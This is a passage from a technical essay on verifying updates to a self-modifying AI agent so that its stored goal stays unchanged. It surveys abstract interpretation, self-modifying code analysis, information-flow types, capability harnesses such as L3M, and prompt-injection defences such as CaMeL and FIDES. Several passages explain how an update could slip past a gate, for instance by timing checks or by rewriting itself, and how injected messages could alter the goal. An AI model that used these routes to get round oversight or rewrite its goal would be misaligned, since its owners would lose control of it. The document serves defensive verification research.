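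The extra precision takes moderately more memory and time. An octagon over n variables takes memory proportional to n², and each operation takes time proportional to n³ in the worst case. Astrée, an analyser for flight-control software, therefore uses octagons to relate only small groups of variables.

Some programs need other shapes. *Vérification de l'absence d'erreurs à l'exécution dans des logiciels industriels critiques* (Cousot, 2007) gives the example of a digital filter that computes each output from the current input and the two previous outputs. The outputs stay within fixed limits, but no interval or octagon is an invariant. The simplest shape that works is an ellipsoid, so the analyzer's designers had to build a domain of ellipsoids.

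When Blanchet and colleagues investigated false alarms, they looked for two kinds of cause. Either the domain could express the invariant but the analysis missed it because an operation's rule or a widening was too coarse, or the domain could not express the invariant at all. They removed the causes one by one for a family of control programs that a single tool had generated from high-level specifications. I expect removing them to be harder for a self-modifying agent, because its updates needn't resemble one another, but it would be easier if the agent always wrote its updates in the same restricted style.

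### What a proof about w leaves out

Update C does not change `w`, so it passes with both intervals and octagons. An analysis could catch it only by describing the choice of plan.

Suppose there are only two plans. Let `s1` and `s2` be their scores under the original scoring function, and let `best` be the score of the plan the agent chooses. The agent still pursues its goal if `best - s1` ≤ 0 and `best - s2` ≤ 0, and both are octagon constraints. The original planner could work like this:

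```
if s1 <= s2:
    best = s1
else:
    best = s2
```

In the first branch, `best` equals `s1` and the test adds `s1 - s2 ≤ 0`, so both constraints hold. They hold in the second branch for the same reason, and the join keeps them. Update C sets `best` to `s1` without a test, so `best - s2` has no bound and the gate rejects the update.

Abstract interpretation can therefore address behaviour as well as the stored goal, but someone has to state the behavioural condition and supply a domain that can express it. To cover lists of any length, the domain would need to express that `best` is no higher than any score seen so far.

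### Completeness and the wording of the code

An abstraction is complete for an operation if replacing the input with its description does not change the description of the output. In symbols, α(f(S)) = f#(α(S)) for every set of states S. The interval domain is complete for adding 5 to a variable, since the tightest range moves up by 5, but not for subtracting one variable from another.

The analysis loses precision at the subtraction in A. After the addition, the pair (`w`, `d`) is one of (10, 0), (11, 1) and so on up to (15, 5). Subtracting gives 10 every time, so the tightest interval is [10, 10]. If the analysis first replaces the six pairs with the ranges [10, 15] for `w` and [0, 5] for `d`, it lets in pairs such as (10, 5), and the result widens to [5, 15]. *Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) studies the condition that no precision is lost this way on a particular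 set S, which it calls local completeness. The subtraction isn't locally complete for these six pairs, but it would be if `d` had a single known value.

A complete abstraction is related to a complete gate but distinct from it. If the analysis of a whole update loses no precision, it gives the tightest possible final range for `w`. That range is [10, 10] whenever `w` is certain to end at 10, so the gate raises no false alarm.

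Whether an analysis loses precision depends on how the code is written. An update that never mentions `w` leaves it unchanged, as A does, but an interval analysis accepts that update and rejects A. If A were written as the single line `w = w + d - d`, an analyser that cancels matching terms before evaluating an expression would find that `w` is unchanged. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the gate because the theorem concerns only the function a program computes, while the gate's verdict also depends on how the program is written.

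The drawback is that verdicts can be hard to predict. Carpenter and Giacobazzi cite Monniaux's warning that small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a program may alter the result of its analysis. A developer could make an insignificant change to a harmless planner and find it refused.

One way to tell a false alarm from a real one is to check whether the analysis could have been more precise. *The Best of Abstract Interpretations* (Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2025) presents a logic for proving that a step-by-step analysis has reached the best possible result in its domain. Such a proof would turn some refusals into findings that the update breaks the stored goal. Suppose the starting description is exact and the best final range for `w` is [5, 15]. Then some real run ends with `w` at 5, so the update does break the goal. No such proof exists for A, because the best interval is [10, 10] and the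 step-by-step analysis gives a wider one.

### Finding an invariant and checking one

Much of the difficulty with loops is finding the invariant. Once someone has suggested `w - i = 10` for update L, with `i` between 0 and 5, a gate can check in one pass, without widening, that the invariant holds before the loop, that the body preserves it, and that it implies `w` is 15 at the exit.

*Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) makes this difference precise. It defines an analyser as an algorithm that takes a program and returns a statement about it from some fixed domain. A verifier takes a program and a statement and returns "true" or "don't know". Both must always halt.

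Any analyser can serve as a verifier that confirms a statement when the analyser's output implies it. If the domain is finite, a verifier can also serve as an analyser by checking every statement and returning the strongest one it confirms. For this to work, the verifier must confirm at least one statement about each program, confirm anything weaker than a statement it has confirmed, and confirm the conjunction of any two confirmed statements if the domain contains it.

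With infinite domains, the conversion can fail. The proof uses the statements "this program halts on input 0 within n steps", one for each n, plus a statement that is true of every program. A verifier for these is easy to build, since it can run the program for n steps and check whether it has halted. An analyser with the same power would have to return the exact number of steps for a program that halts, and the statement that is true of every program for one that doesn't, so it would solve the halting problem.

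As worded, the theorem rules out a conversion for any infinite domain. That is too strong, because if every statement in an infinite domain is true of all programs, the analyser can return any of them. The proof does show that no single method of conversion works for all infinite domains.

A gate can be a verifier because the final statement it needs, that `w` ends at 10, is fixed in advance. It still needs invariants for the loops, but the agent that proposes the update can supply them. A wrong invariant does no harm, because it fails the check and the gate refuses the update.

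### Rewriting a refused update

The verdict depends on how the update is written, so an agent could respond to a false alarm by rewriting the update. Carpenter and Giacobazzi prove a result about how much such rewriting could achieve in principle.

They fix an abstract domain and a set S of inputs, and consider the class of programs that are locally complete for S. For example, suppose the domain is intervals and S is {0, 10}, which is approximated by [0, 10]. A program that returns 100 on input 7 and runs forever on every other input is not in the class. It returns nothing on 0 or 10, but the interval also contains 7, so the approximation includes 100 as a possible output.

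No algorithm can list exactly the programs in this class. To see why, take any program M with an input x, as in the previous section, and write:

```
r(n):   if n is 7:
            run M on x until it halts
            return 100
        otherwise loop forever
```

If M never halts, r never returns anything, so it is in the class. If M halts, r behaves like the program that returns 100 on input 7, so it is not in the class. An algorithm that listed every program in the class could therefore be used to confirm that M never halts, but no algorithm can confirm this for every M that runs forever. Carpenter and Giacobazzi show that no algorithm can list the programs outside the class either, as long as S isn't empty.

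Yet an algorithm can list at least one program for every function that programs in the class compute. It takes each possible program e in turn and replaces it with a modified version:

1. If the input lies outside the description of S, the new program simply runs e.
2. If the input lies inside it, the new program runs e to get an answer.
3. It then runs e on the members of S, a few more steps at a time, and collects the answers.
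4. It returns its own answer once that answer fits the tightest description of those it has collected. If this never happens, it runs forever.

The new program is always in the class, because it omits exactly the outputs that would have made the description of the output too wide. If e was already in the class, it had no such outputs, so the new program computes the same function. A standard result lets us reduce the list to a decidable set that still contains a program for each of these functions. The proof applies to domains that meet two technical conditions, as most domains in use do, including intervals.

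This suggests that a gate could refuse many programs without ruling out many behaviours. It might accept only updates written in a form it can recognise and analyse, so the agent would have to express its ideas in that form.

But the theorem doesn't supply such a gate. If e was outside the class, its replacement runs forever on some inputs where e gave an answer. The replacement computes the same function as e exactly when e is in the class, and no algorithm can decide whether it is. An agent that repaired a planner this way might not know whether the repaired version would sometimes hang.

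Membership in the class also depends only on the function a program computes, so it doesn't guarantee that a step-by-step analysis of the program's text will succeed. For example, the starting states of update A fit the ranges [10, 10] and [0, 5] exactly. Replacing them with those ranges adds no states, so A is locally complete for them, but the interval analysis still rejects it. The replacement programs contain an open-ended search, which probably makes them harder to analyse than the originals. A precise analysis also doesn't show that an update is good, since an update that sets `w` to 3 is easy to analyse precisely.

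For the stored goal, a much simpler rewrite is to add the line `w = 10` at the end of the update. An interval analysis then finds the range [10, 10], whatever the earlier lines did. The extra line has no effect in A, B or L, and it repairs an update that would have left `w` at some other value. So every update that finishes and keeps the stored goal has an equivalent that even an interval gate accepts. This is consistent with the earlier proof that a sound gate misses infinitely many good updates, because the gate still rejects A in its original form.

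The line has to run before anything uses `w`. Update H can change `w` in the middle of a planning round, so H would need the line in every round, just before it chooses a plan. The rewrite also rules out any legitimate change to the weight, and it does nothing about C.

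## Programs that rewrite their own code while running

The soundness argument for abstract interpretation relies on a program's code staying the same while it runs. Updates A, B and C meet this condition, because each is a finished text that the gate can read before the agent installs it. But an update can contain instructions that overwrite other instructions, so the code that eventually runs may not appear anywhere in the text the gate read.

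A program can rewrite its own code while running because ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory. An instruction is a few bytes at some address, and unless the system prevents it, a program can write to that address as it would to any other.

### When the map of the program is wrong

Most analyses start from a control-flow graph, a map of which instruction can follow which. Touili and Ye (2019), in *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code*, give an example where the map is wrong. The bytes `ff 09` at address 2 encode an instruction to push the number 9 onto the stack. Another instruction then overwrites `ff` with `0c`, which changes the first instruction to "jump to address 9", where the program copies a file. An analysis that reads only the original bytes finds no route to address 9 and gives the result that the program never copies the file, so a gate that relied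 on it would issue a false certificate.

Reps, Lim and colleagues explain in *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* that self-modifying code has no fixed link between an address and the instruction stored there. Its control-flow graph is therefore not well defined, and the standard ways of using the graph are unsound.

An analysis doesn't need the map if it includes the code in its description of memory. At each step, it considers every instruction that the bytes at the next address could form. According to Touili and Ye, an analysis by Blazy, Laporte and Pichardie over-approximates the whole memory at each point in a self-modifying program but cannot handle the stack.

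Imprecision about code does much more damage than imprecision about ordinary data. Losing track of a number may widen the range of `w`, but if the analysis loses track of where a write lands and what it contains, it must assume that any instruction may have changed. The next instruction could set `w` to 3 or overwrite more code. The analysis's description soon includes every possible state, and the gate has to refuse the update.

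Reps and colleagues built a tool, MCVETO, that starts from this worst case and refines it. Its first graph contains a wildcard that stands for any instruction. The user names a target, which for the delivery agent could be any state where `w` is not 10. The tool runs the program on particular inputs to try to reach the target. When it finds that a path in the graph is impossible, it splits a node to remove that path. It stops when a run reaches the target or the graph no longer contains a path to it. It may never stop, so a gate would need a time limit.

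### Sets of possible programs

Some programs load code as text and then execute it, so an analysis may have to cover infinitely many possible programs. The obvious method collects all the results that any of these programs could produce, without recording which program produced which result. Kim, Nagy and colleagues (2024) show in *Semantics of Sets of Programs* that this method loses precision when the programs contain loops.

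Suppose the delivery agent loads one of two fragments and runs it twice:

```
              first pass       second pass
fragment 1    w = w + 1        w = w - 1
fragment 2    w = w - 1        w = w + 1
```

Either fragment returns `w` to 10. An analysis that doesn't record which one the agent loaded also includes the case where fragment 1 runs on the first pass and fragment 2 on the second, which gives 12, so it raises a false alarm. Kim and colleagues prove that an analysis avoids this loss of precision if it tracks what each program does on several inputs together, and that no method that keeps less information can work out the behaviour of loops from their parts.

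However, if the agent could overwrite the fragment between the two passes, 12 would be a real result, and the analysis would correctly include it.

### Translating the program into an ordinary one

In principle, self-modification adds nothing to what programs can compute. Bonfante, Marion and Reynaud-Plantey (2009), in *A computability perspective on self-modifying programs*, gave a formal account of how self-modifying programs run and showed how to rewrite them as programs that don't modify themselves. An interpreter shows why this is possible:

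```
repeat:
    instruction = memory[position]
    carry out the instruction and update position
```

An ordinary analysis can handle the interpreter soundly because the interpreter's own text never changes, even if the instructions it carries out overwrite one another. But if the analysis has little information about the contents of `memory`, it must treat each pass through the loop as able to do anything, so it will reject the update as before.

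The translation may also run faster or slower than the original, which a program can detect by reading a clock. Morse and Kozsik (2026), in *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, use this difference to protect software on untrusted computers. Their program computes a checksum of its own code, rewriting the checksum routine as it goes, and checks whether the computation took the expected time. An attacker who ran the program under emulation would have to imitate the effects of the processor's caches, its prediction of upcoming instructions, and the operating system's scheduling. Morse and Kozsik consider this infeasible at practical speed.

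The argument requires a clock that the attacker doesn't control, since otherwise the attacker could replay readings from a genuine run. An ordinary program that imitates self-modifying code also isn't always slower than the original. The simplest self-modifying routine took about 7.9 times as long as its imitation, partly because the processor has to discard instructions it has already begun when a program overwrites them. A more careful layout of the code greatly reduced this slowdown.

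An update could get past a gate by reading the clock and setting `w` to 3 only when it runs at its original speed. Testing the translation would not reveal the problem. A sound analysis can avoid this by treating the clock as an untrusted input and covering every possible reading. It would then also refuse an update that sets `w` to 3 only at a speed no computer can reach, but this false alarm does little harm.

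### Model checking with changing rules

Model checking explores every state of a simplified model of a program. A common model for programs with procedure calls is the pushdown system, which has finitely many control points and a stack of unlimited height. Its rules specify how the program moves between control points and what it adds to or removes from the stack. Touili and Ye (2019), in *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code*, extend this model with rules that replace one rule with another while the system runs.

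A state of the extended model consists of a control point, a stack and the set of rules currently in force. Finitely many rules can form only finitely many sets, so an ordinary pushdown system can simulate the extended model by including the current set in its control point. But n rules can form up to 2^n sets, so the translated system can be enormous. For one randomly generated system with 10,050 ordinary rules and 12 modifying rules, the translation alone took almost 25 days. Touili and Ye's algorithm, which works directly on the extended model, finished the whole check in about a minute.

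The check always halts, which doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem because the model omits most of the program's data. A separate tool, Jakstab, supplies the possible values of registers and memory. The method covers only instructions that write a known value to a known location in the code. The new instruction must also take the same number of operands as the old one. Otherwise, the processor would read the following bytes differently, changing several instructions at once. The method would not cover an agent that assembled new code from the contents of a message.

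Touili and Ye tested the method on self-modifying versions of 892 malware samples and 19 harmless programs. It flagged all the malware and none of the harmless programs. When they treated the self-modifying instructions as ordinary ones, they detected none of the malware, but they had chosen versions whose malicious behaviour was unreachable under that reading. The test is also weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because a method that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless programs would still have about a one in seven chance of clearing all 19.

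A gate for the delivery agent could use the same method to check for any instruction that writes to `w` and that the program can reach, including instructions it creates while running. If the check finds none, the stored goal is safe, provided that Jakstab has missed no possible value. Like the crude gate, this one would refuse A and B.

### Reasoning about the memory that holds the code

Another approach is to prove things about one part of memory at a time. Separation logic, a system for such proofs, has a frame rule:

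```
if      {P} C {Q}
then    {P * R} C {Q * R}
```

The notation `{P} C {Q}` means that if P holds before the code C runs, Q holds afterwards. A star between two statements means that they describe separate parts of memory. So a proof that C works correctly using one part of memory still holds when there is more memory, and whatever was true of the rest stays true.

The usual versions assume that C is fixed. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg (2007) dropped this assumption and, as Touili and Ye describe, treated instructions as data. P can then describe the instructions the program may rewrite, and R can describe code it leaves unchanged. Cai and colleagues established frame rules for this setting, checked the soundness of their system with the proof assistant Coq, and certified examples that run on ordinary x86 processors.

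Touili and Ye object that this method requires users to supply invariants by hand and is too abstract for practical use. The first objection matters less for a gate, since the agent can supply the invariants with the update.

### A frame around the objective module

*Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a logic that also keeps instructions in memory but states what may change. Its central statement, `ensures(P, Q, F)`, means that every run from a state s satisfying P eventually reaches a state s′ such that s′ satisfies Q and the pair (s, s′) satisfies the frame condition F. The usual frame condition, `MAYCHANGE(L)`, requires s and s′ to agree on everything outside L, a list of registers, memory addresses and other parts of the machine.

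Suppose the delivery agent's memory looks like this:

```
100–199   the planner's instructions
200–299   the planner's working memory
300–399   the objective module, with w at 300
```

A new planner rewrites some of its own instructions as it learns which routes are common. Let P be the condition that the planner's initial code is in place, and let Q be the condition that it has chosen a plan. Let L contain the processor's registers and flags and addresses 100 to 299. If someone proves `ensures(P, Q, MAYCHANGE(L))`, then address 300, which stores `w`, holds the same value at the end as at the start. If `w` was 10, it is still 10, however the planner has rewritten itself. The scoring code is also the same at the end, because it too is outside L.

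This condition is more lenient than a ban on writing to `w`, because it compares only the first and last states. Update A satisfies it, although the proof has to show that the subtraction undoes the addition. But the condition would also allow a planner to raise `w` to 15, choose a plan and then restore `w`. To rule this out, the proof also has to cover the state just before each choice. Update C satisfies the condition at every point, because it changes only the planner.

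Now suppose the planner contains this line, where `m` and `v` are numbers from 0 to 255 in an untrusted message:

```
memory[100 + m] = v
```

The write can land anywhere from 100 to 355, so it may overwrite `w`, and the proof fails. Testing that `m` is below 200 keeps this write out of the objective module but doesn't make the planner safe. If `m` is 50, `v` overwrites part of the planner's code and may create an instruction that writes to address 300. The planner must also test that `m` is at least 100, so that the write lands in its working memory, and the proof must show that the planner never executes anything stored there.

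Proofs in this logic can be long. Mazzucato and colleagues report that verifying 1,013 properties of 615 arithmetic routines in a cryptographic library took 860,000 lines of proof, or about 850 per property. The logic supports self-modifying code, but they note that such libraries may not use it, so these figures are evidence that the method scales to real machine code rather than to code that rewrites itself. Buzzetti's *Smocq*, from June 2026, presents a newer system for machine-checked proofs about programs that alter parts of their own instructions. It includes a detailed proof for a toy program and a proof sketch for a realistic hot patcher, a program that repairs other software while that software is running.

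### Replacing code between runs

Much of this difficulty disappears if the agent can change its code only by submitting a new version to the gate and waiting for the result. Each version then has a fixed text and a control-flow graph, so the gate can use the methods of the previous section. The agent loses some speed and convenience, but Bonfante and colleagues' result implies that it can still compute every function it could compute without this restriction. Later sections cover long series of such replacements.

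The gate still has to make sure that a version doesn't modify itself once it is running. CodeSurfer/x86, another tool by Reps and colleagues, shows how this could work. It reports any possible write into the code and any possible jump into data, then continues as if the code had not changed. If the code does change, the tool's later results may be wrong, but it will already have reported the first possible violation. A gate could therefore refuse every update that triggers a report. It would also refuse harmless updates whenever the tool couldn't determine where a write would land.

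Current analysers for AI agents also work on code that stays fixed. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) presents an analyser that reads an agent's Python source before deployment and works out what the agent's tools can access and where data can flow. In 43 real agents, it found 123 paths that could let someone execute code or expose credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each path existed. They explicitly exclude code that modifies itself after deployment and code that a program constructs at run time to escape analysis.

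ACaM marks constructs it can't resolve as unknown rather than safe, and a gate could refuse code with that mark. Someone could also run ACaM on each new version before the agent installs it, so that the analysis covers code replaced between runs. The result would still not be a sound certificate, because ACaM relies on a language model for judgments that static analysis can't make, and that model can be wrong.

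## Type systems that keep untrusted data and new code away from the objective

Unlike ACaM, a type system tracks the flow of data using only fixed rules, so a theorem about those rules applies to every program that passes the check. It gives each variable a label and has a rule for each construct in the language. A program is well typed if the rules can be applied at every level, from its smallest expressions to the whole text. The check always halts and doesn't run the program, so it can be used to screen programs before they run.

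### Trusted and untrusted data

Ken Biba worked out the basic idea for the US Air Force in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Integrity there means consistent behaviour by some standard, and as with goal integrity, the standard itself may be good or bad. Biba proposed several policies, of which only "strict integrity" had much lasting influence, according to Young, in *Modeling Integrity*. It has two main rules:

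- A program may read only data that is at least as trusted as the program.
- A program may write only data that is no more trusted than the program.

Suppose one program reads a file and writes a second, another reads the second and writes a third, and so on. Each program is no more trusted than what it reads and at least as trusted as what it writes, so the last file can't be more trusted than the first. Untrusted data therefore never reaches a trusted file, however long the chain.

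These rules treat a program as a single unit, so they can't stop it from damaging its own data. MITRE calls this an internal threat, lists self-modifying code as an example, and leaves such threats to program verification.

### The rules for assignment and branching

*A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) applied this kind of ordering to the variables inside a program. With two levels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), the ordering is T ≤ U, and information may flow from T to U but not from U to T. In the delivery agent, `w` is trusted and the message value `d` is untrusted.

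An expression has type U if it uses any untrusted variable. A command has type `U cmd` if it assigns only to untrusted variables, while `T cmd` allows assignments to either kind. In the two central rules, τ stands for T or U:

```
assignment:   if    x is a variable of level τ and e has type τ
              then  "x = e" has type τ cmd

branching:    if    e has type τ, and c1 and c2 have type τ cmd
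              then  "if e: c1 else: c2" has type τ cmd
```

A trusted expression can count as untrusted, and a `U cmd` can count as a `T cmd`, but neither conversion works in reverse. A constant such as 10 can have either type.

The assignment rule blocks direct copying, such as `w = d`. The branching rule blocks indirect influence, such as when a program tests `d` and sets `w` to 10 in one branch and 12 in the other. No line copies `d` into `w`, but `d` still determines its value. If a test is untrusted, both branches must therefore have type `U cmd`, so neither may assign to `w`.

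### Noninterference

The property that the rules guarantee is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer proposed in 1982, according to *Stack-based access control and secure information flow*. For two levels, Volpano and colleagues' theorem is:

```
Suppose   c is well typed,
          c started in memory μ finishes in memory μ′,
          c started in memory ν finishes in memory ν′,
          and μ(x) = ν(x) for every trusted variable x.
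Then      μ′(x) = ν′(x) for every trusted variable x.
```

For the delivery agent, μ and ν could be two memories that differ only in the messages it has received. The theorem then establishes the second strength of goal integrity, that nothing untrusted influences `w`.

The proof uses two lemmas. By the first, an expression of type T reads only trusted variables. By the second, a command of type `U cmd` assigns to no trusted variable. The rest is an induction over the steps of the run:

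- If the program assigns to a trusted variable, the right-hand side reads only trusted variables. These agree in both runs, so the new values agree too.
- If it assigns to an untrusted variable, no trusted variable changes.
- If it branches on a trusted test, both runs take the same branch, and the argument applies to that branch.
- If it branches on an untrusted test, the runs may take different branches, but neither branch changes a trusted variable.

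Loops work like repeated branches. The theorem covers only pairs of runs that finish, however, and this leaves a gap:

```
while d == 1:
    d = 1
w = 12
```

This program is well typed. If the message is 1, it runs forever with `w` still at 10. With any other message, `w` ends at 12. If someone stops the stuck program, the message has in effect determined which of the two weights `w` holds. A gate could prevent this by also rejecting any loop whose test or surrounding branch depends on untrusted data. Whether the program hangs would then depend only on trusted data.

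The theorem also assumes a deterministic language. Volpano and colleagues point out that it fails if a program may assign a random number to a trusted variable, because two runs from the same memory can then end differently.

### What the rules do with the updates

The rules reject update A at its first line because `w + d` contains an untrusted variable and `w` is trusted. They reject B because its test reads a message and both branches assign to `w`. Both rejections are false alarms, since both updates leave `w` at 10. The rules track what can influence `w` but not the values it takes, so they don't account for A's two lines cancelling or B's branches agreeing.

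A flow type system accepts update L, which adds 1 to `w` five times and then subtracts 5, because L uses no untrusted data, but an interval analysis rejects it. The type system also accepts an update that sets `w` to 3, since a constant can be trusted. Flow types and abstract interpretation therefore certify different things, and neither accepts every update the other does.

Rewriting fixes A and B easily. In A, the agent can do the arithmetic on an untrusted copy of `w`. In B, it can move `w = 10` out of the branches, so the line runs whatever the message contains. Adding `w = 10` at the end, which satisfied the interval gate, doesn't help here because the forbidden assignments are still in the code.

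Update C passes because it does not change the objective module. If the list of plans is trusted, the type checker would accept C under any choice of labels, since the first plan in the list is as trusted as the best one.

The typing rules are too permissive about constants in a self-modifying agent's updates. Suppose an attacker sends a message that persuades the agent to propose `w = 3`. The attacker chose the number, but the type system treats it like any other constant. The poisoned benchmark described earlier worked in much the same way, because the attack ended up in the text of the hyperagent's instructions.

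A gate can handle this by treating the update's whole text as untrusted and requiring it to have type `U cmd`. By the second lemma, the update then changes no trusted variable. For `w`, this is the crude gate from the start, which refuses every assignment to `w`, but now it has a proof. It protects the stored goal as well as blocking influence. However, it refuses L along with A and B.

### Endorsement

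The owners still need a way to change `w`, but their instruction may arrive as a message, and messages are untrusted. Endorsement is a deliberate exception that turns an untrusted value into a trusted one. Palsberg and Ørbæk proposed an operator for this called `trust`.

Volpano and colleagues note that their theorem no longer holds once this operator is added. The operator makes `w = trust(d)` well typed, so two runs with different messages can end with different weights. The researchers found it hard to characterise what the analysis still guarantees.

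A weaker guarantee still holds if no endorsement takes place inside a branch or loop that untrusted data controls. If two runs start with the same trusted data, endorse the same values and finish, they end with the same trusted data. Untrusted messages can therefore affect `w` only through the endorsed values, which someone has to check separately.

For the delivery agent, a fixed procedure could check the owner's digital signature and then apply `trust` to the new weight. The gate would have to refuse any update that contains its own use of `trust` or changes the procedure. Otherwise, an update could endorse its own change to the goal without the owner's signature.

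### Code that can act only through tokens

Capability types restrict what code can do, whatever data influenced it. A capability is a token that gives its holder permission for a particular kind of action. Suppose the only way to change `w` is this function:

```
set_weight(token, value)
```

If only the objective module can create the token and that module never gives one to the planner, no well-typed planner can call the function, whatever other code it contains and whatever messages it reads. Like the crude gate, this scheme rejects A and B and accepts C.

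The guarantee holds only if code has no other route to `w`, such as writing directly to its memory address, and no other module can forge a token.

### L3M: agents that write their own tools

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) built *L3M*, an agent system based on this principle, at Amazon. L3M is a harness, the software that turns a language model's requests into actions. It is written in Lean 4, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems.

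A person gives the first agent a grant, a record of the files, websites and other resources it may use. When the agent starts, the harness creates a token for each permission in the grant. Every operation on files, processes, the network or the model takes a token as an argument. An agent can start child agents, but only with grants that allow nothing beyond its own.

Agents extend themselves by writing what L3M calls sealed programs. If an agent keeps searching a folder for unfinished work, for example, it can write the search as a short Lean program, which becomes a tool the next time the agent starts. The harness first makes three checks:

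1. The seal. The program must be a single expression with no unsafe code, no added axioms and no way to create tokens. The harness checks its basic shape before Lean processes it further, because that processing can itself run code.
2. The type. A program can reach the outside world only through eleven kinds of operation, and only those it declares. If it fetches a web page without declaring network access, it does not type-check.
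3. The surface. The declared operations must be ones that sealed programs may use, and the agent must hold the tokens for them.

A person can therefore see what authority a program requests by reading its type, without reading its code. The search tool's type lists only reading files. Sealed programs cannot call the model or run shell commands, and they can start child agents only through the usual checks.

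Eisenach and colleagues list seven headline guarantees. All rest on Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, but most have a limited scope:

| What they proved | Further assumptions and limits |
|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a path outside the agent's folders | The proof covers the path's text; the harness checks symbolic links at run time |
| A child's grant never exceeds its parent's when it starts, and no agent grants authority to itself | The bound on later generations covers records that agents can write, but a person can still widen a grant |
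| The harness creates tokens only for permissions in the grant | The build process, not a proof, prevents forged tokens |
| A family of agents cannot spend more than its first member's budget | The proof covers one round of lending, not later loans and repayments |
| An admitted program uses only approved building blocks | The proof covers those it names directly; Lean's processing of the source and the code that carries out operations are trusted |
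| An action that is neither reversible nor limited by a token always gets a review | This holds under the default review setting |
| The harness can restore a file it recorded before an edit | Git, the version-control system that stores the file, must return what it saved |

L3M enforces some properties without proving them. A checking tool runs in every build and rejects code that constructs a token outside the token's own module or bypasses the approved operations. Eisenach and colleagues use the design and tests to argue that the checks together confine a malicious program, but no theorem covers the whole loading process. The trusted base also includes the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel and several other programs.

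To measure how these restrictions affect task completion, they ran Claude Opus 5 three times on each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks. They reported pass@3, which credits a task if at least one attempt succeeds.

| Setup | Pass@3 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, with all permission checks off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, without review | 41.7% |
| L3M with only "tame" tools | 27.0% |
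| L3M with only "tame" tools and no sealed programs | 24.3% |

A tool is tame if the harness can undo its effects or a token limits its reach in advance. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that tame tools deliver about two thirds of what the shell does. Counted by individual attempts, the figure is closer to half, with 18 successes against 34. Sealed programs improved the result by only one task out of 37, which is little evidence of how useful they are. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the gap between L3M with a shell and Claude Code to an untuned harness. Adding a second model to review shell commands raised the number of model calls by about 85% without clearly changing the success rate.

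L3M assumes that an attacker may completely control what the model asks for, and it limits what the model can then do. These limits don't by themselves protect the agent's goal. An agent's standing instructions come from shared files that only a person can change, but each agent has its own copy, which it may edit freely. The agent takes its instructions from that copy the next time it starts, so it could give itself a different goal while its authority stayed the same. To protect `w`, the owners would have to keep it somewhere the agent has no permission to write.

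L3M also includes a form of endorsement. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of build instructions, but a person must approve the file before it runs. The approval applies to a hash, a fingerprint of the file's exact contents, so any later edit cancels the approval.

The theorems need similar protection if agents can edit L3M's source code. The code still builds after a change that weakens a theorem's statement, though not after one that breaks the theorem. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the agent control the specification.

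### Information flow in language-model agents

L3M does not yet track where information goes once an agent has read it. Other designs do, mainly to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that a model reads. This tracking is difficult because a language model, unlike an ordinary program, mixes everything it reads, so any part may affect its answer.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, uses two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a restricted Python program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter can use these tags to check whether the call may use the values passed to it. An injected instruction can change the value of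 a variable, such as an email address, but it can't add a step to the plan.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) studies the design in multi-agent systems and expects it to reduce task completion less as models get better at planning and writing code. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, to verify plans before they run.

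*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the model choose its next step as it goes. Each piece of data carries a label, and a model's output takes the most restrictive label of anything in its input. A policy can then block important actions if untrusted data might have influenced the choice.

With these rules alone, one untrusted email would block such actions for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables and shows the planning model only their names. The model can pass a variable to a tool or ask a quarantined model about its contents. If it asks a yes-or-no question, the policy may endorse the answer (accept it as a basis for action) because it carries only one bit. However, an attacker who controlled ten such answers could choose among 1,024 outcomes.

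Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property than noninterference. Their secrecy theorem covers direct flows of data, but not what an observer could infer from which tools the agent calls. They consider full noninterference too restrictive, because it would forbid most publicly visible actions after the agent had read anything secret. A run-time check also couldn't enforce it exactly, because noninterference compares two runs and the check has access to only one. An update gate that tracked only direct flows would accept B, but it would also accept a version of B that set `w` to 12 in one branch.

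LLMbda, a small formal language for agents, has a noninterference proof in Lean. According to Eisenach and colleagues, its verified interpreter also runs as the harness, though LLMbda represents tools as part of the program.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model. A basic agent without policy checks fell for 152 attacks, and none succeeded once the checks were on. The checks reduced the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack:

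| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Some of the loss is unavoidable under the policy because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures came from the model's trouble with variables, and these should become rarer with better models. OpenAI's o1, for example, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

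The count of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and excluded attacks that altered text without breaking a policy. In practice, someone has to choose the labels without knowing where an attack will come from. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that this version treats a tool without a label as trusted, so a forgotten label could produce a false certificate.

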